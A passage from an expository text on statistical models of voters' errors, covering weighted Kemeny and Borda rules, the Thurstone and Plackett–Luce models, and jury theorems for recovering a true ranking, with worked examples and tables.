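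A model can instead assume from the start that voters judge a pair more accurately when its alternatives are further apart. The simplest such model keeps the comparisons independent, so voters still produce cycles, though fewer of them. A more thorough change is to assume that voters make errors about the quality of each alternative rather than about each pair, which gives consistent rankings without discarding any judgements.

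### Independent comparisons with unequal accuracy

Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon replace C1 and keep C2 and C3. Let k be the number of places between two alternatives in the true ranking, so that k = 1 for neighbours. A voter compares them correctly with probability p(k), which lies between 1/2 and 1 and never falls as k grows. For their detailed results they use a logistic formula:

p(k) = e^(α + β(k − 1)) / (1 + e^(α + β(k − 1))), with α > 0 and β ≥ 0.

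The log-odds of a correct comparison of two alternatives k places apart, ln(p(k)/(1 − p(k))), is α + β(k − 1). α sets the accuracy on neighbours, and β sets how quickly accuracy improves with distance. With β = 0, accuracy is the same at every distance, as Condorcet assumed. With α = 1.1 and β = 0.9, voters are right about neighbours with probability 0.75, about alternatives two places apart with probability 0.88, and about alternatives three places apart with probability 0.95.

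Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon state explicitly that these votes may be cyclic, and for that reason they don't require voters to submit rankings. If the true ranking is a, b, c, a voter produces a cycle by being wrong only about a and c, or by being wrong about both pairs of neighbours and right about a and c. Therefore

P(cycle) = p(1)² · (1 − p(2)) + (1 − p(1))² · p(2).

With an accuracy of 0.75 on all three pairs, the probability of a cycle is 0.1875. Raising p(2) to 0.88 reduces it to about 0.12. Even if p(2) were 1, it would still be 0.0625, because a voter who wrongly places b over a and c over b completes a cycle by correctly placing a over c.

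The improvement is much larger with many alternatives. The table gives the probability that a voter's comparisons form a ranking. The last two columns use the cycle probabilities that Truchon and Gordon computed for two versions of the logistic formula:

| Alternatives | Constant accuracy of 0.75 | Slow rise (0.73, 0.79, 0.83, …) | Fast rise (0.75, 0.88, 0.95, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
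| 4 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 5 |

If accuracy rises fast with the distance between alternatives, a voter with ten alternatives who discards cyclic drafts would need about five drafts, which someone could conceivably do. Even then, the pairwise comparisons in a long enough list will almost certainly contain a cycle.

Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon quote Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin's objection that the Kemeny rule treats some groups of votes as if they came from "non-existent voters with cyclic preferences", and accept that their own model has the same shortcoming. They set out to learn how much the earlier results depend on constant accuracy, and found that it matters a good deal.

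### Votes that count for more when the alternatives are far apart

To find the most likely ranking, we again compare likelihoods. If r is the true ranking, a vote on a pair k places apart has probability p(k) if it agrees with r and 1 − p(k) if it doesn't. Switching one vote from disagreement to agreement therefore raises the logarithm of the likelihood by

L(k) = ln(p(k)/(1 − p(k))).

Every ranking of m alternatives has the same number of pairs at each distance (m − 1 pairs of neighbours, m − 2 pairs two places apart, and so on). The most likely ranking r is therefore the one with the highest total M(r), where each vote that agrees with r on a pair k places apart counts L(k) points. If accuracy is constant, all votes have the same weight and the rule is the Kemeny rule. Otherwise, the weight of a vote depends on the ranking we are testing. For example, a vote on a and c concerns alternatives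 two places apart in the ranking a, b, c but neighbours in a, c, b.

For Young's 13 voters this changes the result. With α = 1.1 and β = 0.9, agreeing votes on neighbours count 1.1 points each, and agreeing votes on the first and last alternatives count 2:

| True ranking | Agreeing votes on neighbours | Agreeing votes on first and last | Total votes (Kemeny rule) | Weighted total M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
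| b, a, c | 11 | 11 | 22 | 34.1 |
| a, b, c | 19 | 6 | **25** | 32.9 |
| b, c, a | 18 | 5 | 23 | 29.8 |
| a, c, b | 8 | 8 | 16 | 24.8 |
| c, b, a | 7 | 7 | 14 | 21.7 |
| c, a, b | 15 | 2 | 17 | 20.5 |

The Kemeny rule selects a, b, c, but b, a, c is now 3.3 times as likely (e to the power 1.2). The largest majority is 11 to 2 for b over c, and the ranking b, a, c places those two at opposite ends, where voters are most reliable. This ranking contradicts the majority of 8 to 5 for a over b, but a and b are then neighbours, and a margin of three votes on such a difficult pair is weak evidence. In general, a, b, c remains more likely than b, a, c only if 3α is greater than 5β.

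The weighted rule can choose a different ranking even when the majority relation is already a ranking. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon give an example with nine voters and four alternatives. The majorities place a over b, a over c, a over d and b over c, each by 5 to 4, c over d by 6 to 3, and b over d by 7 to 2. So a is the Condorcet winner and the majority ranking is a, b, c, d. Suppose accuracy is x for adjacent alternatives, the square root of x for alternatives two places apart, and the cube root of x for those three places apart. If x is below about 0.70, the most likely ranking is b, a, c, d.

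In this example the worst alternative determines which of the two best comes first. At x = 0.6, removing d from the ballot makes a, b, c the most likely ranking. This can't happen under the Kemeny rule, because it satisfies local independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, if some alternatives are consecutive in the result, ignoring all the others doesn't change their order.

Whether this is a defect of the weighted rule depends on how accuracy varies with distance. If accuracy rises with distance, the comparisons with d are evidence about a and b, because an alternative further above d should beat it more often. Since b beat d by 7 to 2 and a beat it by only 5 to 4, ignoring d would discard this evidence. But a losing candidate who defends a can reasonably ask how the organisers know that accuracy rises at the assumed rate.

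### When Borda's ranking is the most likely one

When α = β, the weights are α, 2α, 3α and so on, so each further place multiplies the odds of a correct comparison by the same factor. If the odds of comparing neighbours correctly are 3 to 1, they are 9 to 1 for alternatives two places apart and 27 to 1 for alternatives three places apart. These odds correspond to accuracies of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96, close to the fast rise in the earlier table.

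Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon didn't notice that, in this case, the most likely ranking orders the alternatives by their Borda scores. Truchon (2006) proved this in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*.

His proof swaps neighbours. Since only the proportions of the weights matter, let an agreeing vote on a pair k places apart count k points. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who place x over y. Suppose that r is the most likely ranking and that it places s directly above t. Swapping s and t changes the total M(r) in three ways:

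- On the pair itself, the total loses N(s, t) points and gains N(t, s).
- For each alternative u below both, s moves one place closer to u and t moves one place further away. The total loses N(s, u) and gains N(t, u).
- For each alternative u above both, s moves one place further away and t one place closer. The total gains N(u, s) and loses N(u, t). Since N(u, s) = n − N(s, u) for n voters, and likewise for t, this is again a loss of N(s, u) and a gain of N(t, u).

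In total, the swap subtracts the sum of N(s, x) over every alternative x other than s, which is the Borda score of s, and adds the Borda score of t. No swap can raise the total of the most likely ranking, so the Borda score of s must be at least that of t. This holds for every pair of neighbours in r, so r lists the alternatives in order of their Borda scores. If two neighbours have equal scores, both orders are equally likely, and Truchon treats the two alternatives as tied.

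In Young's example the Borda scores are 14 for a, 16 for b and 9 for c, which gives the ranking b, a, c.

Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda were rivals, and scholars still argue about whose method is better. Truchon presents his theorem as a reconciliation, because the same statistical method gives Kemeny's ranking if accuracy is constant and Borda's if the log-odds are proportional to distance. The choice between the two rules then becomes a factual question about how voters make mistakes. Real voters are unlikely to satisfy α = β exactly, so it also matters how well each rule does when its assumption is only roughly true.

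### Simulated juries

Truchon and Gordon studied this with simulated panels of three and nine judges, who ranked between three and 20 alternatives. They drew each judge's comparisons independently from the logistic formula and discarded any set that contained a cycle. As in the Mallows model, discarding doesn't change which ranking is most likely, but it makes the judges more accurate than the formula's probabilities. With three alternatives, accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.78 for neighbouring alternatives and from 0.88 to 0.94 for the first and last.

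They compared five rules: the maximum likelihood rule with the correct α and β, the Kemeny rule, the Borda rule, and two rules from figure skating. The International Skating Union's 1994 rule goes mainly by each skater's median rank. Its 1998 rule counts how many opponents each skater beats or ties with in majority votes, and uses Borda scores to break ties. The main measure of error is the number of pairs that the result puts in the wrong order, with a tie counting as half an error. The table gives the order of the rules for nine judges and four to six alternatives:

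| Accuracy at one, two and three places | Rules from smallest to largest average error |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.80, 0.92 | maximum likelihood, Borda, 1994, 1998, Kemeny |
| 0.75, 0.88, 0.95 | maximum likelihood, Borda, 1994, 1998, Kemeny |
| 0.73, 0.79, 0.83 | maximum likelihood, 1998, Kemeny, 1994, Borda |
| 0.75 throughout | 1998, Kemeny (here also maximum likelihood), 1994, Borda |

The Borda rule comes second when accuracy rises fast, and last when it rises slowly or not at all. The Kemeny rule does the reverse. Truchon's theorem suggests this pattern, since the Borda rule is the maximum likelihood rule for a particular fast rise. In the last row, the 1998 rule narrowly beats the maximum likelihood rule. This is possible because the maximum likelihood rule gives the best chance of getting the whole ranking right, not necessarily the fewest errors on average.

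The size of the panel also affects how the rules compare. With three judges and accuracies of 0.75, 0.88 and 0.95, the Borda rule did worst for three to five alternatives and best for eight or more, though Truchon and Gordon could run the maximum likelihood rule only for up to seven alternatives, because it has to check every ranking. Many of the Borda rule's mistakes are ties between neighbouring alternatives, so it compares better with the other rules under error measures that penalise ties lightly.

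No rule can make up for very poor judges. With a constant accuracy of 0.6 and only three alternatives, all the rules missed the true ranking more than half the time, even with nine judges.

In practice nobody knows α and β, so Truchon and Gordon also ran the maximum likelihood rule with wrong values of β. When the true value was 0.9, using 1.5 still let it beat every other rule except Borda for panels ranking three or five alternatives, but using 1.75 made it do worse than all the others. When the true value was 0.3, even using 0.5 made it do worse than the Kemeny rule. An organiser with only a vague idea of how accuracy rises with the distance between alternatives may therefore do better with a simple rule.

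The simulations also show that independent comparisons rarely form a ranking when there are many alternatives. For a constant accuracy of 0.75 and nine alternatives, Truchon and Gordon needed half a billion draws to obtain 36,000 panels of nine judges. With ten alternatives, four days of computing produced 2,278 panels.

### One impression of each alternative

Distance in the ranking is only a rough guide to how hard two alternatives are to compare. The best candidate for a job may be far better than the second, while the second and third are almost equally good, though each pair is one place apart. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes a survey in which 303 Viennese students compared six universities in pairs and said which they preferred. In the fitted model, London, ranked first, has a 66% chance of being preferred to Paris, ranked second, but Barcelona, ranked third, has only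 just over a 50% chance of being preferred to St. Gallen, ranked fourth.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in 1927 that uses quality directly. He was studying how people tell physical sensations apart. In its simplest version, each alternative has a true quality, and a voter perceives it with a random error:

perceived quality of x = true quality of x + error.

The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread σ for all alternatives. The voter forms one impression of each alternative and sorts the alternatives by these impressions, so the result is always a ranking.

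The probability of placing x over y is

Φ((quality of x − quality of y) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Accuracy therefore rises with the difference in quality. If the qualities are evenly spaced and voters are right about neighbours with probability 0.75, they are right with probability 0.91 at two places and 0.98 at three.

C2 fails in this model because the voter uses the same impression of a when comparing it with b and with c. The perceived difference between a and b has correlation 1/2 with the perceived difference between a and c, and −1/2 with the perceived difference between b and c.

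Thurstone's name is also used for a model with independent comparisons. In *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (2014), which is about students grading each other's work, the grader draws fresh impressions of both items for every pair. The accuracies on single pairs can be the same as before, but cycles are possible again. With accuracies of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.91, the probability of a cycle is about 11%. Anyone who uses "the Thurstone model" for rankings therefore needs to check whether it draws impressions once per alternative or once per comparison.

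*Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes an intermediate model by Yoshio Takane, in which the voter has one impression of each alternative but makes a further error in each comparison. If these further errors are zero, all votes are rankings. If they are the only errors and are independent of each other, the comparisons are also independent and C2 holds. Real jurors who judge pairs one at a time probably fall between these two cases, since they remember something about each alternative but don't judge it exactly the same way twice.

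### Choosing the best, then the best of the rest

The Plackett–Luce model is named after R. Duncan Luce, who published the underlying axiom in 1959, and Robin Plackett, who published a model for whole rankings in 1975. Each alternative has a positive number called its strength. The voter picks the first alternative with probability proportional to its strength, then picks the next from those remaining in the same way, until all are ranked.

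Suppose a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1. The voter ranks a first with probability 4/7 and then ranks b over c with probability 2/3, so the ranking a, b, c has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.381. By Luce's axiom, the odds between two alternatives don't depend on what else is available. The voter therefore ranks a over b with probability 2/3, b over c with probability 2/3, and a over c with probability 4/5.

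*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) treats the Plackett–Luce model and Thurstone's model as members of one family, in which each voter sees each alternative's true value plus independent noise and ranks the alternatives by these noisy values. The noise is normal in Thurstone's model and follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, in Plackett–Luce.

Without C2, the accuracies on the three pairs don't determine the probabilities of the rankings. For comparison, take a voter who compares the pairs independently with the same accuracies (2/3, 2/3 and 4/5) and discards cyclic drafts:

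| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Independent comparisons, cycles discarded |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8/21 = 0.381 | 16/37 = 0.432 |
| a, c, b | 4/21 = 0.190 | 8/37 = 0.216 |
| b, a, c | 8/35 = 0.229 | 8/37 = 0.216 |
| b, c, a | 2/35 = 0.057 | 2/37 = 0.054 |
| c, a, b | 2/21 = 0.095 | 2/37 = 0.054 |
| c, b, a | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/37 = 0.027 |

The true ranking has probability 0.381 in one model and 0.432 in the other. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because discarding cycles raises the accuracy of the submitted votes to about 0.70 on neighbouring alternatives and 0.86 on a and c. But a gap of this size is also possible when the two models' accuracies match exactly.

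Exactly one of a ranking and its reverse, such as a, b, c and c, b, a, is right on each pair. We can therefore take some probability away from a, c, b and the same amount from its reverse, b, c, a, and give these amounts to a, b, c and c, b, a, without changing the accuracy on any pair. Starting from the Plackett–Luce column and moving as much as possible between such pairs of rankings, we find that voters who always submit rankings and have accuracies of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 may submit the correct ranking, a, b, c, with a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 8/15 (0.533).

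The difference can decide an election. Suppose seven voters submit these rankings:

- 2 submit a, b, c;
- 3 submit a, c, b;
- 2 submit b, c, a.

Voters rank a above each of the other alternatives by 5 to 2, and b above c by 4 to 3. The Kemeny and Borda rules both select the ranking a, b, c. Suppose we know that the best alternative has strength 4, the second best 2 and the worst 1, but not which is which. If voters compare each pair independently with the corresponding accuracies, the ranking a, b, c is twice as likely as a, c, b, whether or not they discard cycles. But under the Plackett–Luce model, a, c, b is 1.39 times as likely as a, b, c.

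The difference comes from the two voters who submitted b, c, a. Their ranking of b first suggests that b is better than c. But they then chose c over a, which is more likely if c is the second-best alternative (probability 1/3) than if it is the worst (1/5). The two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out, so each of these ballots favours a, b, c by only 1.2 to 1, whereas a ballot of a, b, c favours it by 2 to 1.

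In practice, the strengths are usually unknown, so analysts estimate them from the votes along with the ranking. The same difficulty remains, because the estimates depend on the assumed model of voters' errors.

### Which rules are optimal for some kind of error?

So far we have started with a model of voters' errors and worked out the best rule. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm turned the question around in 2005 and asked which common voting rules are maximum likelihood rules for any noise model at all. They required voters to be independent given the truth and to have the same error probabilities. Without independence between voters the question would be trivial, because one could simply give probability zero to every set of ballots on which the rule fails. Their answer depends on whether the unknown truth is a whole ranking or only the best alternative:

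| Rule | Optimal for some model when the truth is a ranking | Optimal for some model when the truth is a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that give points for each position (plurality, Borda, veto) | yes | yes |
| Single transferable vote | yes | no |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | no | no |

The positive results use models constructed for the purpose. For example, plurality, which counts only first places, is optimal for finding the winner if voters are more likely to rank the best alternative first than any other and their ballots are otherwise random. This model would suit voters who can sometimes recognise the best alternative but know nothing about the rest.

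The negative results rest on a simple test. Suppose two groups vote separately and the same outcome is the most likely one for each. Because the groups are independent, the likelihood for all the votes is the product of the two groups' likelihoods, so that outcome is also the most likely one for the combined electorate. A rule that picks the same outcome for both groups but a different one for the combined electorate therefore can't be a maximum likelihood rule.

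The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, fails the test for winners. Suppose the first group has 13 voters: six rank the alternatives b, a, c; four rank them a, b, c; and three rank them c, a, b. The rule eliminates c, whose three votes go to a, and a beats b by 7 to 6. The second group is the same with b and c exchanged, so a wins there too. But in the combined electorate b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so the rule eliminates a. The two groups produce different full rankings (a, b, c and a, c, b), so the example doesn't count against the rule when the truth is a ranking.

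In *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia later qualified the result for the single transferable vote. No single noise model makes it optimal for electorates of every size, although one exists for any fixed upper limit on the number of voters. They also proved that a rule that treats all alternatives alike is a maximum likelihood rule for rankings if and only if each vote gives some number of points to every possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins.

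*Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) extends this to other kinds of ballots and outcomes. The points are the logarithms of the probabilities. Conversely, one turns points into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all possible votes. That sum has to be the same for every possible truth, like the constant Z in the Mallows model, a condition Pivato calls balance.

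These theorems exclude some rules but leave many, and we seldom know the right model for choosing among them. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that statisticians often handle this by fitting several models and checking which best predicts held-out votes. But Berker and colleagues object that this approach may be mistaken where people have legitimate differences of opinion, and that it rules out many voting rules with attractive properties.

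They propose a method that needs no noise model. It randomly splits the voters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and selects the rule whose two results agree most closely on average over such splits. In their experiments with votes from known models, the method generally selected the maximum likelihood rule for the model when that rule was among the candidates.

The method is useful when nobody knows how voters err, but it measures agreement between the two groups rather than accuracy. If most voters overrate the same candidate, both groups will tend to make the same mistake, and a rule that reliably reproduces that mistake will score well.

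## When majority rule recovers the correct ranking

The best voting rule depends on how voters' errors are modelled, and with only seven or nine voters the choice of model can change the result. The model matters much less in a large group. If the voters are independent of each other and more often right than wrong on every pair, pairwise majority voting will almost certainly produce the true ranking, however a voter's errors on different pairs are related.

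### The large-group theorem

Suppose n voters judge m alternatives, and their accuracy on every pair is at least 1/2 + δ, for some δ above 0. The voters are independent of each other (C3), but a voter's errors on different pairs can be related in any way. The votes may be rankings, or they may contain cycles. Then

P(majority relation = true ranking) ≥ 1 − (m(m − 1)/2) · exp(−2nδ²),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. With m and δ fixed, the exponential shrinks to zero as n grows, so the probability tends to 1.

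The proof starts with a single pair. The expected share of correct votes is at least 1/2 + δ, so the majority can fail only if the actual share is at least δ below its expected value. The probability of such a shortfall is at most exp(−2nδ²) by Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent quantities.

For votes that are simply right or wrong, the bound has a short proof. Let p = 1/2 + δ and φ = (1 − p)/p. Give each voter the number √φ if they are right about the pair and 1/√φ if they are wrong, then multiply the n numbers together. If at least half of the voters are wrong, the product is at least 1. A quantity that is never negative reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its expected value, so the probability of a failed majority is at most the expected value of the product. Since the voters are independent, that is the product of their separate expected values.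 A voter with accuracy p has the expected value

p√φ + (1 − p)/√φ = 2√(p(1 − p)) = √(1 − 4δ²),

and a more accurate voter has a lower one. The majority therefore fails with probability at most (1 − 4δ²)^(n/2). This is no more than exp(−2nδ²), because 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x).

The majority relation differs from the true ranking only if the majority fails on at least one pair. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Adding the error probabilities of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs therefore gives the formula. The proof needs C3 because it multiplies probabilities across voters, but it does not need C2 because it only adds them across pairs.

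With five alternatives there are ten pairs. If p = 0.6 and we accept a 1% chance of error, we need 10 · exp(−0.02n) ≤ 0.01. This holds when n is at least ln(1000)/0.02 ≈ 345.4, so 346 voters suffice. The bound overestimates the number needed, since fewer than 240 voters are enough if we compute the error probability for each pair exactly before adding.

The number of alternatives has little effect on the size of the group:

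| Alternatives | Pairs | Voters that suffice (p = 0.6, 1% error) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 286 |
| 5 | 10 | 346 |
| 10 | 45 | 421 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 656 |

Accuracy affects the bound far more. At p = 0.51, the bound for five alternatives rises from 346 voters to 34,539. The hardest pair determines δ, so two almost equally good alternatives can require a very large group, even if everyone can see that the others are worse.

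Voters can differ in accuracy. Hoeffding's bound still holds if their average accuracy on each pair is at least 1/2 + δ, even if some voters are wrong more often than right.

In a large group, dependence between pairs can also change the probability of a correct ranking only slightly. With 101 voters and p = 0.6, the majority is right about any one pair with probability 0.979. For three alternatives, the probability that it is right about all three pairs is therefore between 1 − 3 × 0.021 = 0.937 and 0.979. With three voters and p = 0.75, the corresponding range is much wider, from 0.53 to 0.84.

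### Three voters

When three voters with p = 0.75 compare three alternatives independently, the majority is right about each pair with probability 0.844. All three majorities are right with probability 0.844³, or about 0.60, and they form a cycle with probability 0.844 × 0.156, or about 0.13.

Now suppose the voters discard cyclic drafts, so that their votes follow the Mallows model with φ = 1/3. The true ranking then wins with probability 0.68. A majority cycle requires the three voters to submit a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, or else a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, b, a. From the Mallows probabilities, the chance of this is

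6 × (27 × 3 × 3 + 9 × 9 × 1)/52³ = 0.014.

The dependence between pairs does not explain the whole improvement, because discarding also raises accuracy in comparing the best alternative with the worst from 0.75 to about 0.87. To separate the two effects, the last two rows of the table describe voters who always submit rankings but have an accuracy of exactly 0.75 on every pair.

| How each of the three voters judges | Accuracy on a–b, b–c, a–c | Majority gives the true ranking | Majority cycle |
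|---|---|---|---|
| Independent comparisons | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Independent comparisons, better on a–c | 0.75, 0.75, 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Mallows votes | 0.75, 0.75, 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| a, b, c half the time; otherwise any other ranking except c, b, a | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| a, b, c three quarters of the time; otherwise c, b, a | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84 | 0 |

Almost all of the gain in correct rankings comes from the better accuracy on a and c. The dependence mainly reduces the number of cycles.

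Dependence between a voter's judgements can also help by itself. With an accuracy of 0.75 on every pair, three voters who submit rankings recover the true ranking with a probability between 0.64 and 0.84, depending on how each voter's errors on different pairs are related, compared with 0.60 for independent comparisons. The probability is highest when each voter gets either every pair right or every pair wrong, because a majority that is right about one pair is then right about all of them.

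### When voters are usually wrong about one pair

The theorem requires an accuracy above 1/2 on every pair. It isn't enough for voters to be right about most pairs, or right on average. Suppose the true ranking is a, b, c and voters independently submit rankings with these probabilities:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20% |
| a, c, b | 10% |
| b, a, c | 10% |
| b, c, a | 30% |
| c, a, b | 30% |

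Each voter is right about a and b with probability 0.6, and about b and c with probability 0.6, but about a and c with probability only 0.4. In a large group, the majority will therefore place a over b, b over c and c over a, which is a cycle even though every vote is a ranking. By the same bound as before, a group of 501 voters produces this cycle with probability above 0.999.

The Kemeny rule doesn't solve the problem. The rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b each agree with an average of 1.6 pairwise comparisons per vote, so chance differences in the totals decide between them. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the Kemeny rule selects the true ranking approaches about 30%.

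Consistent voters' accuracy on the distant pair, a and c, is at least the sum of their accuracies on the two neighbouring pairs, minus 1. This follows from the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used to test for changing rankings. If voters are right about each neighbouring pair more than 75% of the time, they must be right about a and c more than half the time. In the Mallows, Thurstone and Plackett–Luce models, accuracy is never lower for alternatives that are further apart, so voters who are right about each neighbouring pair more than half the time are also right about a and c more than half the time.

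In this example, the probability of a majority cycle tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. When all six rankings are equally likely, it tends to only 8.77%. Every pairwise accuracy is then exactly 1/2, so the large-group theorem doesn't apply, and the majority result doesn't converge to the true ranking or to any particular cycle as voters are added.

Mossel, who traces the calculation to Guilbaud's work of 1952, derives the figure from the correlation between pairs. Consider the majority's answers to three questions: is a over b, is b over c, and is c over a? In a single vote, the answers to any two of these questions have correlation −1/3, and the vote totals have the same correlation. In a large group the totals behave like normal variables, and two normal variables with correlation −1/3 fall on the same side of their averages with probability

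1 − arccos(−1/3)/π = 0.3918.

The majority therefore gives the same answer to any two of the questions with probability 0.3918. All three pairs of answers match if the majority relation is a cycle, and exactly one pair matches otherwise. If P is the probability of a cycle, the average number of matching pairs is 1 + 2P. This average is also 3 × 0.3918, so P is 0.0877.

In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, Sauermann (2022) proves that the worst case for majority voting, for any number of alternatives, occurs when voters draw only from the cyclic shifts of one ranking, each with equal probability. Some researchers had thought the worst case was all rankings being equally likely. With three alternatives, the cyclic shifts are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Three such voters produce a majority cycle with probability 2/9, compared with 5.6% when all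 rankings are equally likely. With 101 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner is about 1 in 1,200, and it falls exponentially as the group grows. If a, b, c is the true ranking, each voter is right about each neighbouring pair with probability 2/3 but about a and c with probability only 1/3, so this is a stronger version of the same failure.

### Errors that voters share

The other premise is independence between voters, which shared evidence can undermine even when the ballot is secret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared concepts, shared methods or a noisy room can also undermine it, and such common causes usually make voters' errors positively correlated.

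Suppose that the evidence about a pair is sound with probability 0.8 and misleading with probability 0.2. Each voter is right about the pair with probability 0.6 if the evidence is sound and 0.4 if it is misleading. A voter's overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, which is above the theorem's threshold of one half. However, as the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy tends to 0.8 instead of 1, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

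Treating the evidence as given might make the voters' errors independent, but their accuracy would then be below 1/2 whenever the evidence was misleading. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between the two premises. In its more realistic version of the jury theorem for two options, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy tends to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that the circumstances are neutral.

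When voters share errors, the result depends on how errors on different pairs are related, even in the largest groups. Suppose the evidence about each pair is sound with probability 0.8. If the same evidence lies behind all three comparisons, and is sound or misleading for all of them together, the majority in a large group finds the true ranking 80% of the time. If each pair has its own evidence, which misleads independently of the rest, the majority finds the true ranking only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, and the majority relation is a cycle 16% of the time. The whole electorate then behaves like one voter with accuracy 0.8 in Condorcet's model. A cycle can occur even if everyone submits a ranking. In the group with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, only the evidence about a and c is misleading.

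Voters may also copy one another. In a classic model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently, with probability p of being right. If the leader is wrong about a pair, a voter gets it right with probability (1 − π)p. At p = 0.6, this falls below 1/2 once π exceeds 1/6, and the majority in a large electorate will then probably repeat the leader's mistake.

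In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) converts π into a correlation. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². At the threshold π = 1/6, this is 1/36, or less than 0.03. A correlation that few people would notice can therefore make the majority vote of a very large group no more accurate than one voter.

The effect is worse for rankings. Suppose the leader is a Mallows voter with φ = 2/3, and each other voter copies the leader's ranking with probability 0.3 and otherwise casts an independent Mallows vote. With three alternatives, the majority relation converges to the leader's ranking, which is correct with probability only 0.28.

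In other models there is no single leader, and voters copy whomever they meet. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, study a choice between two options in which a few people never change their minds, while everyone else repeatedly copies someone chosen at random. With three fixed supporters of the right option and two of the wrong one, each of the other voters ends up right 60% of the time. As the number of these other voters grows, the majority's accuracy tends to 11/16, or about 69%. With 30 and 20 fixed supporters it tends to about 92%, because the voters copy each other less. If they copied only the fixed supporters, their votes would be independent and the majority's accuracy would tend to 1. The majority can't get a whole ranking right more often than it gets any one pair right, so these limits also cap its accuracy on rankings.

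In a later version of the model, voters sometimes adopt the opposite of the view they encounter. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, find that even a slight but lasting tendency to do this lowers the accuracy of individuals and majorities to 1/2 as the electorate grows. In their simulations, networks with a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly interacted with their neighbours.

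Some kinds of dependence are less harmful. Braha and de Aguiar cite a 2017 result by Pivato that large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks to zero. To adapt this to rankings, we can take V to be the largest variance, over all pairs, of the share of correct votes. By Chebyshev's inequality, the majority is wrong on any given pair with probability at most V/δ². Summing over pairs, the majority relation is the true ranking with probability at least 1 − (m(m − 1)/2) · V/δ². If each voter's errors are correlated with those of at most k others, V is at most (k + 1)/(4n), which tends to zero as n grows with k fixed. Jurors can therefore discuss the case with a few friends without undermining the result, provided that the groups of friends stay small as the jury grows.

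When a mistake is widespread, organisers may need to ask for more than people's own rankings. *SP-Rank* (2026) collects rankings on questions about geography, films and paintings with known answers, along with each person's prediction of how others will vote. "Surprisingly popular" voting favours answers that get more support than people predicted. The idea is that people who know the truth often know that most others are mistaken. In all three subjects, this method recovered the true ranking more accurately than the same voting rules without the predictions.

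### How many votes different rules need

A large group can use rules other than the Kemeny rule. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) defines a rule as pairwise-majority consistent if it returns the majority relation whenever that relation is a ranking. The Kemeny rule has this property, and so do Copeland's method, ranked pairs and several others. These rules can disagree when the majorities form a cycle, but if voters are independent and sufficiently accurate, a cycle becomes very unlikely as the group grows.

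Caragiannis and colleagues show that every pairwise-majority consistent rule returns the true ranking with probability 1 − ε given on the order of ln(m/ε) Mallows votes. The proof uses Hoeffding's bound and adds the error probabilities, as above. It also needs δ to stay above a fixed value as m grows. This holds in the Mallows model because voters are least accurate on neighbouring alternatives, and their accuracy on those pairs is p whatever the value of m.

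No rule can improve on this order of growth. Swapping two neighbours in the true ranking changes the number of disagreements with each vote by exactly one. The likelihood of n votes under the swapped ranking is therefore at least φ^n times their likelihood under the true one. There are m − 1 such swaps, and a rule that reliably recognises each swapped ranking when it is true will sometimes choose it when it is false. For the error to be at most ε, the number of votes must satisfy

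φ^n · (m − 1)(1 − ε) ≤ ε.

With five alternatives and φ = 2/3, any rule needs at least 15 votes to keep the chance of error to 1%. The Kemeny rule with random tie-breaking needs the fewest votes. It is the maximum likelihood rule for this noise model, but that alone doesn't guarantee this, since Caragiannis and colleagues construct another noise model in which the maximum likelihood rule needs more votes than necessary.

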